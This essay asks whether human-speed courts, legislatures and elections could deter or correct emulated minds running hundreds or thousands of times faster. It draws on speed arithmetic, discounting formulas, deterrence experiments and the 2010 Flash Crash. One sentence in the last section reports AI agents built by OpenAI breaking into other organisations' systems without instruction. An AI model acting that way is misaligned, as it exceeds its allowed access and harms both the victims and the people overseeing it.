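# Can courts, legislatures and elections that work at human speed constrain emulated minds that run much faster?

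## How fast could emulated minds run, and how long would a human trial or term of office seem to them?

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to reproduce a particular person's brain in software, closely enough that the software behaves as that person would. Researchers would scan the brain, record its cells and connections, and build a computer model that passes signals along the same connections. *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016), an economist's book-length forecast, calls such a model an "em", though "emulation" is the more common word. An emulation would remember the original person's life and share their skills and temperament. Because it is software, whoever controls the hardware could also copy it, pause it, or run it faster than a living brain. At a thousand times human speed, it would experience about six weeks for every hour a judge experiences.

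Courts, legislatures and elections work over months and years, and were designed for people who live at ordinary human speed. No human emulation exists, so nobody can observe whether these institutions could constrain much faster minds. Claims about this rest on argument, arithmetic, or comparison with fast machines already in use. The speeds and durations below are mostly arithmetic, and are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them.

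### How far off emulation is

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the fullest recent survey of the field, distinguishes simulation, which matches a system's outputs by any means, from emulation, which matches them by reproducing the internal causes. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent one. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it was missing. I think the distinction matters for law too, because a legal threat works on a person through fear, shame and foresight, and there is reason to expect it to work on a copy only if the copy has the same internal mechanisms.

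Emulating a brain takes a map of its wiring, recordings of its activity, and a computer able to run the resulting model. Researchers have complete wiring maps for the roundworm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly, and have imaged whole brains of larval zebrafish. In the mouse, they have densely reconstructed one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, containing about 120,000 neurons. The largest human sample is about the same size, less than a millionth of a whole brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. Even at $100 each, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion to reconstruct, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a larval zebrafish.

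Recording of neural activity is further behind. A wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly each connection acts, so modellers need activity data to tune their models, and no team has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. The best figures are about 80 percent for larval zebrafish and half for the worm. In mice, the record is about a million neurons, around one percent of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to stay extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, so researchers emulating a human brain would probably have to infer function from structure, which nobody can yet do reliably.

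The 2025 survey also estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. In 2016, Hanson guessed that emulations would arrive within roughly a century. Nothing in the survey supports a much nearer date on current methods, though mapping costs have fallen in large part because of AI tools that trace neurons automatically, and those tools are improving.

### Why software can outrun neurons

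*Scales*, a chapter of Hanson's book, compares neurons with electronics in two ways, the first of which is signal speed. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, or 150 million metres per second. The circuit board's signals are therefore between about one million and 300 million times faster. If transit delay were the only limit, and the emulated brain were the same physical size as a real one, that ratio would be the greatest possible speed-up.

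The second comparison concerns the time it takes to work out whether a neuron should fire. A real neuron usually needs at least 20 milliseconds to react. The fastest circuits Hanson cites switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second. A computer needs many switching cycles to calculate one firing, so the achievable speed-up, written *s*, is

*s* = (neuron's reaction time) ÷ (cycles per firing × time per cycle).

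Hanson supposes that emulating each firing takes 10,000 cycles, or 15 billionths of a second. Dividing 20 milliseconds by that gives a speed-up of a little over a million. But nobody knows how much detail a faithful emulation needs, and his switching time is that of the fastest known circuits, which he says energy and cooling might rule out. An ordinary processor running at 3 billion cycles per second would give a speed-up of about 6,000 at 10,000 cycles per firing, and 60 at a million. So physics allows emulations to run far faster than humans, but engineering limits could remove most of that speed-up.

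In *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), a paper on the limits and consequences of faster computing, Anders Sandberg points out that very fast computation has to be small. Light covers about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, and parts that must exchange results every cycle can be no further apart than light can travel in that cycle. If transit delay were the only limit, an emulation spread over a hall of computers a hundred metres across would run roughly a thousand times slower than one that fitted inside a skull.

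Present hardware is far below these ceilings. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulating a mammal-sized brain in real time strains computers even when the neurons are simplified. The main bottlenecks are memory and the links between processors. They estimate that a mouse brain would need about 0.1 petaFLOP/s (a hundred trillion arithmetic operations per second) and one to two terabytes of memory. One top graphics processor can do that much arithmetic but has at most 288 gigabytes of memory.

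### What more speed costs

Different parts of a brain work at the same time, so an operator can speed up an emulation by adding processors and giving each a smaller piece of the brain. Hanson therefore expects the cost of running an emulation to rise in proportion to its speed, between about a millionth of human speed and about a million times human speed. *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, by AI Impacts, explains that halving an emulation's speed roughly halves the computing power it needs but leaves its memory needs about the same, because it still has to store the same brain.

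If the computing for one human-speed emulation costs *c* per hour and storing its brain costs *m* per hour, then an emulation running at *s* times human speed costs *cs* + *m* per clock hour. It experiences *s* hours in that time, so each hour of its experience costs *c* + *m*/*s*, which falls toward *c* as speed rises. An employer who wants a thousand hours of work would pay slightly less for one emulation at a thousand times human speed than for a thousand at human speed, and would get the result in the same hour without having to coordinate a team. Under these assumptions, running minds at human speed saves no money, except at low speeds, where some other cost such as idle time comes in.

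The proportional rule may fail at high speeds because of communication between processors. If each processor simulates a small cube of brain tissue, its arithmetic depends on the cube's volume, and its traffic with neighbours depends on the cube's surface area. Speeding up the emulation by adding processors means giving each one a smaller cube. A cube with a thousandth of the volume has a hundredth of the surface area, so each unit of arithmetic needs ten times as much communication. Long nerve fibres that cross the brain add to the traffic. Since the links between processors are already a bottleneck at human speed, costs could start to climb faster than speed well below Hanson's million.

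Zanichelli and colleagues put the requirements of a simplified mouse neuron at 0.3 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons need the same resources, which is a generous assumption, one human brain at normal speed would need roughly 0.03 to 0.3 exaFLOP/s and one to three petabytes of memory. The first supercomputer to pass one exaFLOP/s did so in 2022. At *s* = 1,000, the computation needed for one mind rises to 26 to 340 exaFLOP/s, while the memory needed stays the same. A thousandfold speed-up would therefore be very expensive for the first emulations and would become ordinary only after computing had become much cheaper.

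### Where the figure of 1,000 comes from

Discussions of fast emulations usually cite Hanson's estimate. In the book's opening chapter, he writes that the typical em "runs near a thousand times human speed", and in a later chapter, *Variations*, he puts the common range at 250 to 4,000 times human speed. He thinks hardware would allow faster speeds, but he bases the figure of 1,000 on which speed would suit emulations that work for a living in a competitive economy.

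Rapid economic growth would push speeds up. Hanson expects an economy of emulations to double in size every month or so, because factories could make workers as fast as they make machines. Jobs would change quickly too, and running faster would help workers finish their careers before their early training became outdated. A career of 100 subjective years takes about 36 days of clock time at *s* = 1,000, while the economy doubles roughly once. At *s* = 100 it takes a year, and the economy doubles about a dozen times.

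Distance gives emulations a reason to run more slowly. They would meet in virtual rooms, and a meeting feels natural only if signals go back and forth faster than the participants can react. For emulations at 1,000 times human speed, Hanson puts the limit at 15 kilometres, which is enough to meet anyone in a fair-sized city. A human reaction takes about a tenth of a second, so theirs would take a ten-thousandth, and in that time light can travel 15 kilometres and back. At a million times human speed, the limit falls to 15 metres.

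So about 1,000 times human speed is just fast enough for a long career to fit inside one doubling of the economy, and still slow enough for emulated minds across a whole city to talk without lag. The career argument depends heavily on the economy doubling every month, which is among the most disputed claims in the book. The world economy today takes something like 15 years to double. At that rate, a century-long career would fit inside one doubling at about 7 times human speed, and career length would no longer be a reason to expect a speed of 1,000.

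Competition could still favor speed. Sandberg describes markets in which the fastest participant takes most of the gain, so buying speed can be profitable even at inefficient prices. He cites claims that a one-millisecond advantage in share trading was worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Hanson expects speeds to vary. The first emulations would run near human speed, managers and software engineers would run faster than other workers, and typical speeds might fall as cities grew and signals took longer to cross them. His figure of 1,000 times human speed is best read as an informed guess about one kind of economy. Speeds 10 or 100 times the human rate are at least as plausible if the economy grows more slowly or hardware is more expensive, and the difference matters a good deal for courts.

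### What the institutions do, and how long they take

Courts respond to particular conduct by penalising people, awarding compensation, or ordering someone to stop or to put something right. Legislatures change the rules for everyone, usually after some harm has shown the old rules to be inadequate. Elections let the governed remove the people who hold power. All three mostly work after the fact, and accountability here means having to answer afterwards for what one did.

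The worry about fast emulations begins with a claim about ordinary people, that a good part of human good behaviour depends on these institutions. People keep contracts, pay taxes and leave office on time partly out of conscience and habit, and partly because a court, a new law or the next election could reach them if they did not. If that is right, a copy of a decent person might not stay decent once the consequences had receded beyond any horizon it plans for. How much the mere delay of a penalty weakens it is an empirical matter about humans. The length of the delay, for an emulation, is multiplication:

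subjective time = *s* × calendar time.

Calendar time is the time measured by clocks and biological people, and subjective time is the time the emulation experiences. The formula assumes that the emulation runs continuously at one speed. If its speed changes, subjective time is the sum of each stretch of calendar time multiplied by the emulation's speed during that stretch. No subjective time passes while the emulation is paused.

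The calendar figures here are from the United States, whose federal courts publish median times every year. In recent years a felony case has taken roughly ten months from filing to disposition. A civil suit that goes to trial has taken close to three years, though most suits settle or are dismissed first. The Speedy Trial Act sets a nominal limit of 70 days from indictment to trial, but real cases run much longer because it permits many exclusions. A bill in Congress has at most two years to pass, since unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends. A president serves a four-year term.

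| Event | Calendar time | At *s* = 10 | At *s* = 100 | At *s* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour of a hearing | 1 hour | 10 hours | 4 days | 42 days |
| Emergency statute passed in a day | 1 day | 10 days | 100 days | 2.7 years |
| Nominal limit, indictment to trial | 70 days | 1.9 years | 19 years | 192 years |
| Federal felony case, typical | about 10 months | 8 years | 83 years | 830 years |
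| Federal civil suit that reaches trial | about 3 years | 30 years | 300 years | 3,000 years |
| Ordinary statute, longest a bill can take | 2 years | 20 years | 200 years | 2,000 years |
| Presidential term | 4 years | 40 years | 400 years | 4,000 years |

At *s* = 10, a felony case takes eight years of the defendant's life and a presidential term lasts most of a career. That is bad, but people have lived under slow courts and long-reigning monarchs, and a defendant could expect to live to see the end of the case. At *s* = 100, a felony case takes a human lifetime, and at *s* = 1,000 it takes longer than most states have existed.

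If Hanson is right, the mismatch is worse than the last column suggests. He expects emulated minds to become inflexible after a few subjective centuries and then to retire to much slower speeds or end, so an emulation that committed a crime at the height of its career would be past working age before the verdict. He also expects most emulations at any moment to be short-lived copies, many of which do about an hour's work and then end. At 1,000 times human speed, that hour takes 3.6 seconds of clock time. He thinks the early era of emulations might last only a year or two of calendar time before something stranger replaced it, so a president elected at its start would still be in office at its end.

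For a felony case to feel as long to an emulation as a ten-month case feels to a human, the court would have to finish it in a month at *s* = 10, three days at *s* = 100, and a little over seven hours at *s* = 1,000. At *s* = 1,000, the equivalent of a four-year term would last 35 hours.

### The fastest that humans have managed

Human institutions can act much faster than they do on average. Judges in many countries grant emergency orders the same day someone asks for them, sometimes without hearing the other side. On 18 April 2025 lawyers for a group of Venezuelans detained in Texas asked the US Supreme Court to block the detainees' removal from the country, and the court did so before 1 a.m. the next day. On Saturday 12 April 2025 the British Parliament met and passed a law giving ministers control over steelworks, and the law took effect that day. In March 1933 the US Congress received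 an emergency banking bill, passed it and sent it to President Roosevelt within a single day.

A recent example is South Korea, where President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late in the evening of 3 December 2024 and the National Assembly voted to lift it about two and a half hours later. Removing him from office took 122 days from the declaration. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court confirmed his removal on 4 April 2025.

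For an emulation at *s* = 10, the Assembly's vote would have come after about a day and the removal after a little over three years, soon enough that a would-be offender would have to take both into account. At *s* = 1,000, the vote would have come after more than three months and the removal after 334 years. Even a quick emergency order, signed perhaps twelve hours after it was requested, would leave an emulation at that speed well over a year to continue the conduct it forbids.

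These cases also had advantages that a fast offender would not provide. Everyone in Seoul knew within minutes what the president had done, because he had announced it on television, and the legislators had a single yes-or-no question to decide. The British government had been negotiating over the steelworks for weeks. Emergency procedures speed up the decision, usually after people have noticed the problem and agreed on what it is. Sandberg argues that people still need time on a human scale to conceptualise a new situation and deliberate on it, however fast the machines run. Clerks and computers can speed up the paperwork, but someone still has to read the filing, and a judge who spends forty minutes on it uses up four weeks of the defendant's time at *s* = 1,000.

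### What does not speed up

Running an emulation faster does not speed up the communications and machinery around it. Sandberg's review finds that computing is far from its physical limits but communication is close to its own, because signals in cables and optical fibre already travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. Motors, valves and vehicles respond more slowly still, and their response time tends to grow with their size. For the emulation, all these delays stretch in the same proportion as a trial does. At *s* = 1,000, a network delay of 100 milliseconds, which is ordinary for a message across an ocean and back, feels like 100 seconds. A half-hour drive across town feels like three weeks, and a ten-hour flight like fourteen months. Hanson concludes that emulations would find physical transport painfully slow, would make things close to where they use them, and would hardly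 bother with space travel.

This limits what a fast offender can do, and it limits some offences far more than others. Take any scheme and split it into *W*, the thinking and typing measured at human pace, and *P*, the waiting for networks, machines, goods or other people. Only the first part speeds up, so the whole scheme takes

*W*/*s* + *P*

on the clock. Computer scientists know the same relation as Amdahl's law: the part of a job that nobody can accelerate sets a floor under the whole.

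Two made-up crimes show how much the advantage of speed depends on *P*. Suppose an embezzlement carried out entirely in software needs thirty days of work and one hour of waiting for remote computers. A person working without rest would take about thirty days, and an emulation at *s* = 1,000 would take about an hour and three quarters. Now suppose a smuggling operation needs thirty days of planning and thirty days for the goods to travel. The person would take sixty days and the emulation about thirty. If a court takes ten months over either crime, as in a typical felony case, the emulation could in that time repeat the embezzlement more than 4,000 times, compared with ten for the person, but could complete only about ten smuggling runs, compared with five.

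By the same formula, some software crimes would speed up more than others. An intrusion that needs 10,000 exchanges in sequence with a machine overseas takes at least 17 minutes of clock time, however fast the intruder thinks, whereas a machine in the same building would reply a thousand times sooner. A fraud that depends on deceiving a biological person has to wait for that person to read the message and reply. Sandberg observes that the slowest participant sets the pace of any interaction, which gives fast systems a reason to deal mostly with one another. The law would fall furthest behind crimes in which the offender, the victim and whatever is stolen are all software in the same city, such as stealing a copy of someone's mind or emptying an account that another emulation manages.

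Physical delay offers less protection at small scales. Hanson expects fast emulations with robotic bodies to use small ones, because small limbs can respond quickly enough to match a fast mind. He puts the natural height of a body for an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed at two millimetres. A thief of that size could handle small objects such as chips and cables at the speed of its mind. To carry off anything heavy, it would have to wait for a lorry, which would travel no faster for an emulation than for the police.

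## Would the slowness of courts and elections leave fast minds unconstrained?

The argument that slow courts and elections would leave fast minds unconstrained depends on how delay affects two mechanisms, deterrence and correction. Deterrence works through the offender's expectation of being punished later. Correction stops harmful conduct, and sometimes undoes its effects, whatever the offender thinks. A long delay could defeat either mechanism without the other. For example, an emulation that dreaded a verdict 800 years off might still cause a disaster by accident, long before any court could stop it. Another that cared nothing for the future might commit only thefts that a court could fully reverse.

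### How delay weakens a threat

Since the 1960s economists have modelled a would-be offender as someone who compares the gain from a crime with the penalty they expect. The gain usually comes at once and the penalty later, so the penalty counts for less. For an emulation, the threat deters if

*p* × *F* × exp(−*r* × *s* × *T*) > *G*.

Here *G* is the gain, *p* the chance of punishment, *F* the penalty in the same units as the gain, *s* the speed-up and *T* the delay in calendar years. The discount rate *r* measures the offender's impatience. At 3 percent, each year the offender experiences before the penalty reduces its weight by about 3 percent.

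Suppose the penalty comes after a year and a half, which is between the typical lengths of an American felony case and a civil suit that reaches trial. The table shows what share of its full weight the penalty carries in the offender's decision, under three assumptions about impatience.

| Speed-up | Delay as the offender lives it | 3% per subjective year | 0.1% per subjective year | 3% per calendar year |
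|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 years | 96% | 99.9% | 96% |
| 10 | 15 years | 64% | 99% | 96% |
| 100 | 150 years | 1% | 86% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 1,500 years | practically zero | 22% | 96% |

In the 3 percent subjective column, a legislature could make up for the loss at *s* = 10 by raising penalties by half. At *s* = 100 it would have to raise them about ninetyfold, and at *s* = 1,000 no penalty would be large enough.

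Rearranging the formula gives the highest speed at which a threat still works:

*s* = ln(*pF*/*G*) ÷ (*rT*).

Quicker punishment deters fast minds far more effectively than harsher punishment. If punishment takes eighteen months, the chance of it is one in two and the penalty is ten times the gain, the threat works up to about 36 times human speed. Raising the penalty to a hundred times the gain raises that limit only to 87, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the penalty. Keeping the original penalty and cutting the delay to one month raises it to about 640.

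By this calculation, elections do worse than courts because they can be further off. For an official who faces the voters in four years, the prospect of losing office keeps 30 percent of its weight at *s* = 10 and less than a thousandth of one percent at *s* = 100.

All of this assumes that emulations discount by subjective time, which they might not. People discount the future for several reasons. Dislike of waiting, and the feeling that one's distant future self is almost a stranger, would presumably follow subjective time. The chance that the penalty never arrives, because the government falls or the data centre burns down, follows calendar time, as do market interest rates. If the calendar reasons dominate, the penalty keeps 96 percent of its weight at any speed, and the argument that delay weakens deterrence fails. Human evidence cannot settle which reasons dominate, because subjective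 and calendar time pass at the same rate for humans. Sandberg points out, however, that fast change usually brings more uncertainty and so steeper discounting, which would raise the calendar discount rate in a fast economy.

Delay weakens a fixed fine more than a loss of assets. In Hanson's economy, which doubles every month, a fixed sum shrinks over eighteen months to about one part in 260,000 of its original share of the economy. Assets grow while the case is pending, so losing them remains a larger penalty. Suppose they grow at a rate *g* per calendar year, and the case takes *T* calendar years. For a mind that runs at *s* times human speed and discounts the future at a rate *r* per subjective year, the weight of the penalty becomes exp((*g* − *rs*)*T*), which increases with delay as long as *s* stays below *g*/*r*. With monthly doubling and a 3 percent discount rate, that limit is about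 280 times human speed. With a doubling every 15 years, as in today's world economy, it is about 1.5.

Owners who plan far ahead may be more exposed to late confiscation than this suggests. Someone who could sell a portfolio today but plans to keep it for two thousand subjective years evidently values having it then at no less than today's price. Confiscation would cost them at least that much, however late it came. But an offender with 1,500 subjective years before judgment can sell, hide or give away the assets first. The threat therefore works only if a court freezes the assets early or seizes the hardware the offender runs on, and slow courts are badly placed to order either in time.

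### What experiments on swift punishment found

Cesare Beccaria argued in 1764 that swift and certain punishment deters better than severe punishment, and criminologists still analyze deterrence in terms of certainty, severity and swiftness. Research on imprisonment broadly supports him on certainty. Longer sentences seem to add little deterrence, while a higher chance of punishment adds more. The evidence on swiftness is thinner and mixed.

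Nagin and Pogarsky's *Time and Punishment* (2004) distinguishes two reasons a distant penalty may not influence someone. Some people think about the penalty and deliberately give it little weight, which is the discounting the formula describes. Others act without considering the future at all. In an earlier survey of students about drink-driving, the same two criminologists found that the certainty of punishment deterred more reliably than its severity, and that its speed made no detectable difference.

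Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence*, tested the swiftness of punishment in a laboratory with 296 people. Participants guessed which card had been drawn from a deck of 32 and earned more for a right guess. Four times in 28 rounds they could cheat by looking at the card, which cost a charity money. An investigation had a 25 percent chance of catching each act of cheating, and anyone caught paid a fine and sat out a round.

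When cheaters learned the result and paid the penalty at once, participants cheated at 38 percent of their opportunities. When the penalty came two rounds later, they cheated at 53 percent, or at 50 percent if they also had to wait two rounds for the result. When they waited two rounds for the result and four for the penalty, cheating fell back to 37.5 percent. Buckenmaier and colleagues attribute the fall to dread, the unpleasantness of waiting under uncertainty, which adds to the penalty. This explanation is plausible, but no group learned the result at once and then waited four rounds for the penalty, so the design cannot separate the effect of uncertainty from that of a longer wait. The fall from 50 to 37.5 percent was also only marginally significant.

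Everyone received their earnings at the end of the session, to keep discounting to a minimum, so the experiment provides evidence about dread but little about *r*. Buckenmaier and colleagues cite earlier studies that consistently found people discount losses less than gains, but differ on whether the rate for losses is positive, zero or negative. The formula is extremely sensitive to this rate. If people do not discount losses at all, a penalty 1,500 years away keeps its full weight.

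Delay might also raise *F*. According to the Association for Psychological Science, third parties favour longer sentences and larger fines the longer an offender has gone unpunished, even when the delay was outside the defendant's control. But nothing suggests that judges would raise sentences ninetyfold.

The best-known field evidence comes from probation. In 2004 Steven Alm, a judge in Hawaii, started a programme called HOPE for probationers at high risk of failing. It was based on the theory that crime attracts reckless and impulsive people, who respond better to a mild penalty that is immediate and nearly certain than to a severe one that is late and unlikely (Hawken and Kleiman 2009, *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions*). The judge warned each probationer in person that he would enforce the rules. Probationers called a hotline every weekday morning to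 learn whether they had to take a drug test that day. Officers arrested anyone who failed and sometimes brought them to court within hours. The usual sanction was a few days in jail.

The first randomised trial of HOPE probation found large effects. Bulman reports in *Hawaii HOPE* that over one year, 21 percent of HOPE probationers were arrested for a new offence, compared with 47 percent of those on ordinary probation. HOPE probationers also failed 13 percent of their drug tests, against 46 percent, and missed 9 percent of their appointments, against 23 percent. More than half of the American states later set up similar programmes.

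The effects mostly disappeared when researchers repeated the trial elsewhere. *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation with Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore, Dawes and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that randomly assigned 1,504 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas to HOPE or ordinary probation. In the HOPE group, 40 percent were arrested again and 28 percent were convicted of a new offence, compared with 44 and 26 percent on ordinary probation. HOPE probationers missed fewer appointments and had fewer positive drug tests at follow-up interviews, but they spent more days in jail and cost more. A trial of a similar programme in Delaware also found no reduction in drug use or crime. In Hawaii itself, a longer follow-up found no significant difference in the share of people facing new charges, though HOPE probationers still had their probation revoked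 half as often.

Alm replies that HOPE always assumed good rehabilitation alongside the sanctions, and that the grant programme behind the replication described something closer to sanctions alone. He may have a point, although the four sites already offered various kinds of treatment. Together, the trials suggest that swift sanctions help people keep rules that someone checks constantly, but have little reliable effect on crime in general.

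### Why this evidence cannot reach delays of centuries

The longest delay in the card experiment was four rounds of a 45-minute session, and HOPE replaced delays of weeks or months with delays of hours or days. An emulation at *s* = 1,000 would wait 1,500 years for the penalty in the table, which is longer than any person has lived. Even HOPE's penalties would be slow for such an emulation. Of everything the replication measured, the sites had the most trouble holding a hearing within three days of a violation, and the emulation would experience those three days as eight years. HOPE also made punishment more certain, so its trials could not isolate the effect of speed even over short delays.

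The disappointing replication does not show that delay is harmless. At a discount rate of 3 percent, bringing a hearing forward from nine months to three days raises the weight of the penalty by only about 2 percent, so the formula predicts almost no effect on patient people. If probationers are instead so impatient that a nine-month wait halves the weight of a penalty, swift hearings should matter to them a great deal. But the penalty would then barely deter an emulation with the same impatience, even at *s* = 10, because a year and a half of calendar time would halve its weight twenty times, to about a millionth.

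The dread result is more favourable to slow courts, because it suggests that a long wait might itself be a punishment. But in the theory that Buckenmaier and colleagues find most compatible with their data, people also gradually adjust to a loss they expect. Centuries of waiting might be terrible, or the dread might fade after the first decade.

### When correction arrives too late

The correction lag is the calendar time between a harmful act and when an institution stops or reverses the act's effects. This lag matters whether or not anyone is impatient, so the correction argument is the stronger of the two.

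Sandberg takes the idea from control theory. A person with slow reactions who steers a boat will oversteer, making it sway from side to side. A delay has the same effect as observing the system less often, so the controller acts on old data. If the system moves too fast, the controller loses track of it, sometimes with catastrophic results, and can be worse than having no controller. If controller and system speed up together, nothing changes. The outcome therefore depends on the ratio of their speeds, which emulation would change by a factor of *s*.

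A slow court could fail in both of these ways. By the end of a ten-month case at *s* = 1,000, the evidence would be about eight centuries old to the emulated minds involved. The court might then forbid a practice that everyone had abandoned, or break up a firm that now had innocent owners. Sandberg's example of falling off is an empire that loses a rebelling province if the rebels can build an army before the emperor's troops arrive.

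The damage done in the meantime depends on how the harm grows. If it accumulates steadily, the total is proportional to *s*. If it compounds at a rate *k* per subjective year, as stolen money does when the thief invests it, then harm that starts at *H* grows over a lag of *L* calendar years to

*H* × exp(*k* × *s* × *L*).

If *k* is 5 percent and the lag is ten months, the harm grows by about half at *s* = 10 and 65-fold at *s* = 100. At *s* = 1,000 the formula gives a factor of about a billion billion, which is impossible because the harm would first reach some ceiling, such as all the money there is to steal. A theft that starts at a millionth of the ceiling would reach it in 276 subjective years, which is about 100 days at *s* = 1,000 and nearly three years at *s* = 100. A ten-month case would therefore end well before the theft reached the ceiling at *s* = 100, but long after at *s* =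 1,000.

Shortening the lag greatly reduces harm of this kind. With an emergency order signed twelve hours after the theft, the harm at *s* = 1,000 would have grown by only 7 percent. But some harms compound much faster than investments. An emulation might steal a copy of someone's mind and set the copies to stealing more, so that their number doubles every subjective week. At *s* = 1,000 a subjective week lasts about ten minutes, so twelve hours is long enough for 71 doublings, though available hardware would stop the growth long before that.

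A long lag does less damage if the court can put things right afterwards. It can return money with interest and restore title to property, even after centuries of subjective time, provided the assets and the parties still exist. But however quickly it rules, it can't reverse the use of non-renewable resources or the release of information, two examples Sandberg mentions. Among emulations, the worst irreversible acts would include deleting every copy of a person or holding someone captive. Someone imprisoned in software for twelve hours at *s* = 1,000 would lose well over a year of life, which no judgment could give back.

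Some acts would become irreversible simply because subjective time had passed. Human law usually bars civil claims after a few years, partly because witnesses forget and people build their lives around how things stand. At *s* = 1,000, a six-year limit would expire in a little over two days if it were measured in subjective time, before most plaintiffs had found a lawyer. If it were measured in calendar time, a court could upset arrangements that had stood for six thousand subjective years.

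Courts and legislatures can usually correct a new kind of harm only after it occurs. Criminal statutes generally apply only to conduct after they take effect, so the first people to exploit a gap cannot be punished under the law that eventually closes it. Sandberg calls situations where people must act and no policy exists "policy vacuums," and he expects more of them as computing gets faster.

### Slow constitutions and fast local rules

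Slow institutions can still govern fast events if quicker ones operate beneath them. Sandberg observes that human systems have layers that act on different timescales, with constitutions changing slowly beneath laws, policies, social norms and fashions. Real organisations have fast subsystems at the bottom because the strategic level often cannot notice, understand and react to a challenge in time. An empire with slow messengers, for example, authorises its governors to put down revolts themselves. On this view, a constitution that changes once in a generation can work even for very fast citizens, if something faster applies its principles day to day.

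Problems arise when a gap opens between neighbouring layers. Sandberg thinks such a gap may have contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, since regulators did not understand the changing financial instruments they were supposed to oversee. With emulations, the gap would open just below the human-run institutions. Suppose that business customs shift every two years, about as long as a slow statute takes to pass. Among emulations at *s* = 1,000, the same customs would shift every eighteen hours, so they would change about a thousand times while a legislature was passing a law to govern them.

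Decentralising carries its own risk, because a governor with enough troops to crush a revolt could also start one. Sandberg notes that when local processing speeds up but communication does not, the fast parts of an organisation may be held back, which gives them a reason to break away.

### Restraints that do not wait for a court

The 3 percent discount rate suits people with perhaps fifty years ahead of them, but an emulation that expected to live for millennia might be far more patient. At 0.1 percent per subjective year, the penalty in the earlier example, worth ten times the gain and with an even chance of being imposed, would still barely deter the crime at *s* = 1,000. Retiring to a slower speed would also strengthen deterrence. An emulation that worked for 300 subjective years at *s* = 1,000 after the crime and then retired to human speed would have lived about 301 years by the verdict,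 instead of 1,500, and would have a long retirement to lose. Neither patience nor retirement would help deter a copy that its owner plans to end after an hour's work. The copy would not exist long enough to be punished, so a threat could influence it only through its concern for others, perhaps including the original it came from.

Fear may also be a small part of why people obey the law. Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* argues from interviews with Chicago residents that people comply mainly because they think the law is legitimate and its demands are right. A faithful emulation would start with the same convictions, but it is uncertain how long they would last without enforcement. After German occupiers arrested much of the Danish police force in September 1944, reported robberies in Copenhagen rose from about ten a month to more than a hundred. Most residents robbed nobody, so habit evidently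 mattered a lot, but a minority had been holding back because of the police. Wartime shortages make the case hard to interpret. It also lasted only months, whereas an emulation running at *s* = 1,000 would live through about eight centuries without enforcement during a ten-month trial.

Fraud and embezzlement seem not to have risen much in Copenhagen in those months, perhaps because the victims of such crimes usually know who did it. Perhaps the best reply, then, is that fast victims and bystanders could respond to an offender at once by refusing to trade, closing accounts, warning others or cutting off access. To them the offender would be moving at ordinary speed. Running faster would not lengthen the subjective delay before peers' penalties, so in the deterrence formula these would keep their weight even when a court's penalties had lost all of theirs. Much of the good behaviour of biological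 people already depends on such sanctions.

Peer pressure works only on an offender whom others can identify and who needs their cooperation, and an emulation rich enough to run its own hardware might not need it. A crowd of fast emulations could also mistakenly ruin or delete an innocent person in seconds of calendar time, and a court would be as late to correct that mistake as it was to deal with the original offence.

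Biological people would be the least protected. They could not react in time, and emulations that could might have little reason to help them if they dealt mostly with one another. An emulation that cheated other emulations would risk its reputation among its neighbours, but if it cheated a biological pensioner, those neighbours might never hear of it or might not care.

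## What happened when human institutions had to govern machines that already act faster?

Nobody can measure how long a court would take to catch up with an emulation, but trading programs and AI agents already act much faster than the people responsible for them, and the dates of their accidents are known. On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and recovered in about half an hour, in what became known as the Flash Crash. In the summer of 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into other organisations' systems without being told to. In both cases the problem was corrected long before anyone had to answer for the harm.

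### The Flash Crash, minute by minute

The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies and trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, reconstruct that afternoon from the exchange's trading records and quote the official account by staff of the two US market regulators. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

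High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within milliseconds, bought much of what was sold early on. After about nine minutes they began to sell too. This raised the volume of trading, which made the fund's program sell faster (WatersTechnology, *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*). The fast traders then mostly traded with one another. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they traded 27,000 contracts among themselves in about 14 seconds. By 2:45:28, standing offers to buy had fallen to less than one percent of their level that morning, and the price had dropped 5.1 percent in 13 minutes.

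At that moment the exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds because the next sales would have pushed the price outside a preset range. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and rose 6.4 percent over the next 23 minutes. The fund's program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51.

The evidence that the pause ended the fall is good but not conclusive. In slides presented later that month, the SEC and CFTC (2010) date the rebound from the pause, and CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th* (2010) puts the day's low in the same second as the pause. But CME Group had an interest in crediting its own safeguard, and buyers might have returned at that price anyway. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that fast traders worsened the crash but did not cause it, and they recommend wider use of such short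 pauses.

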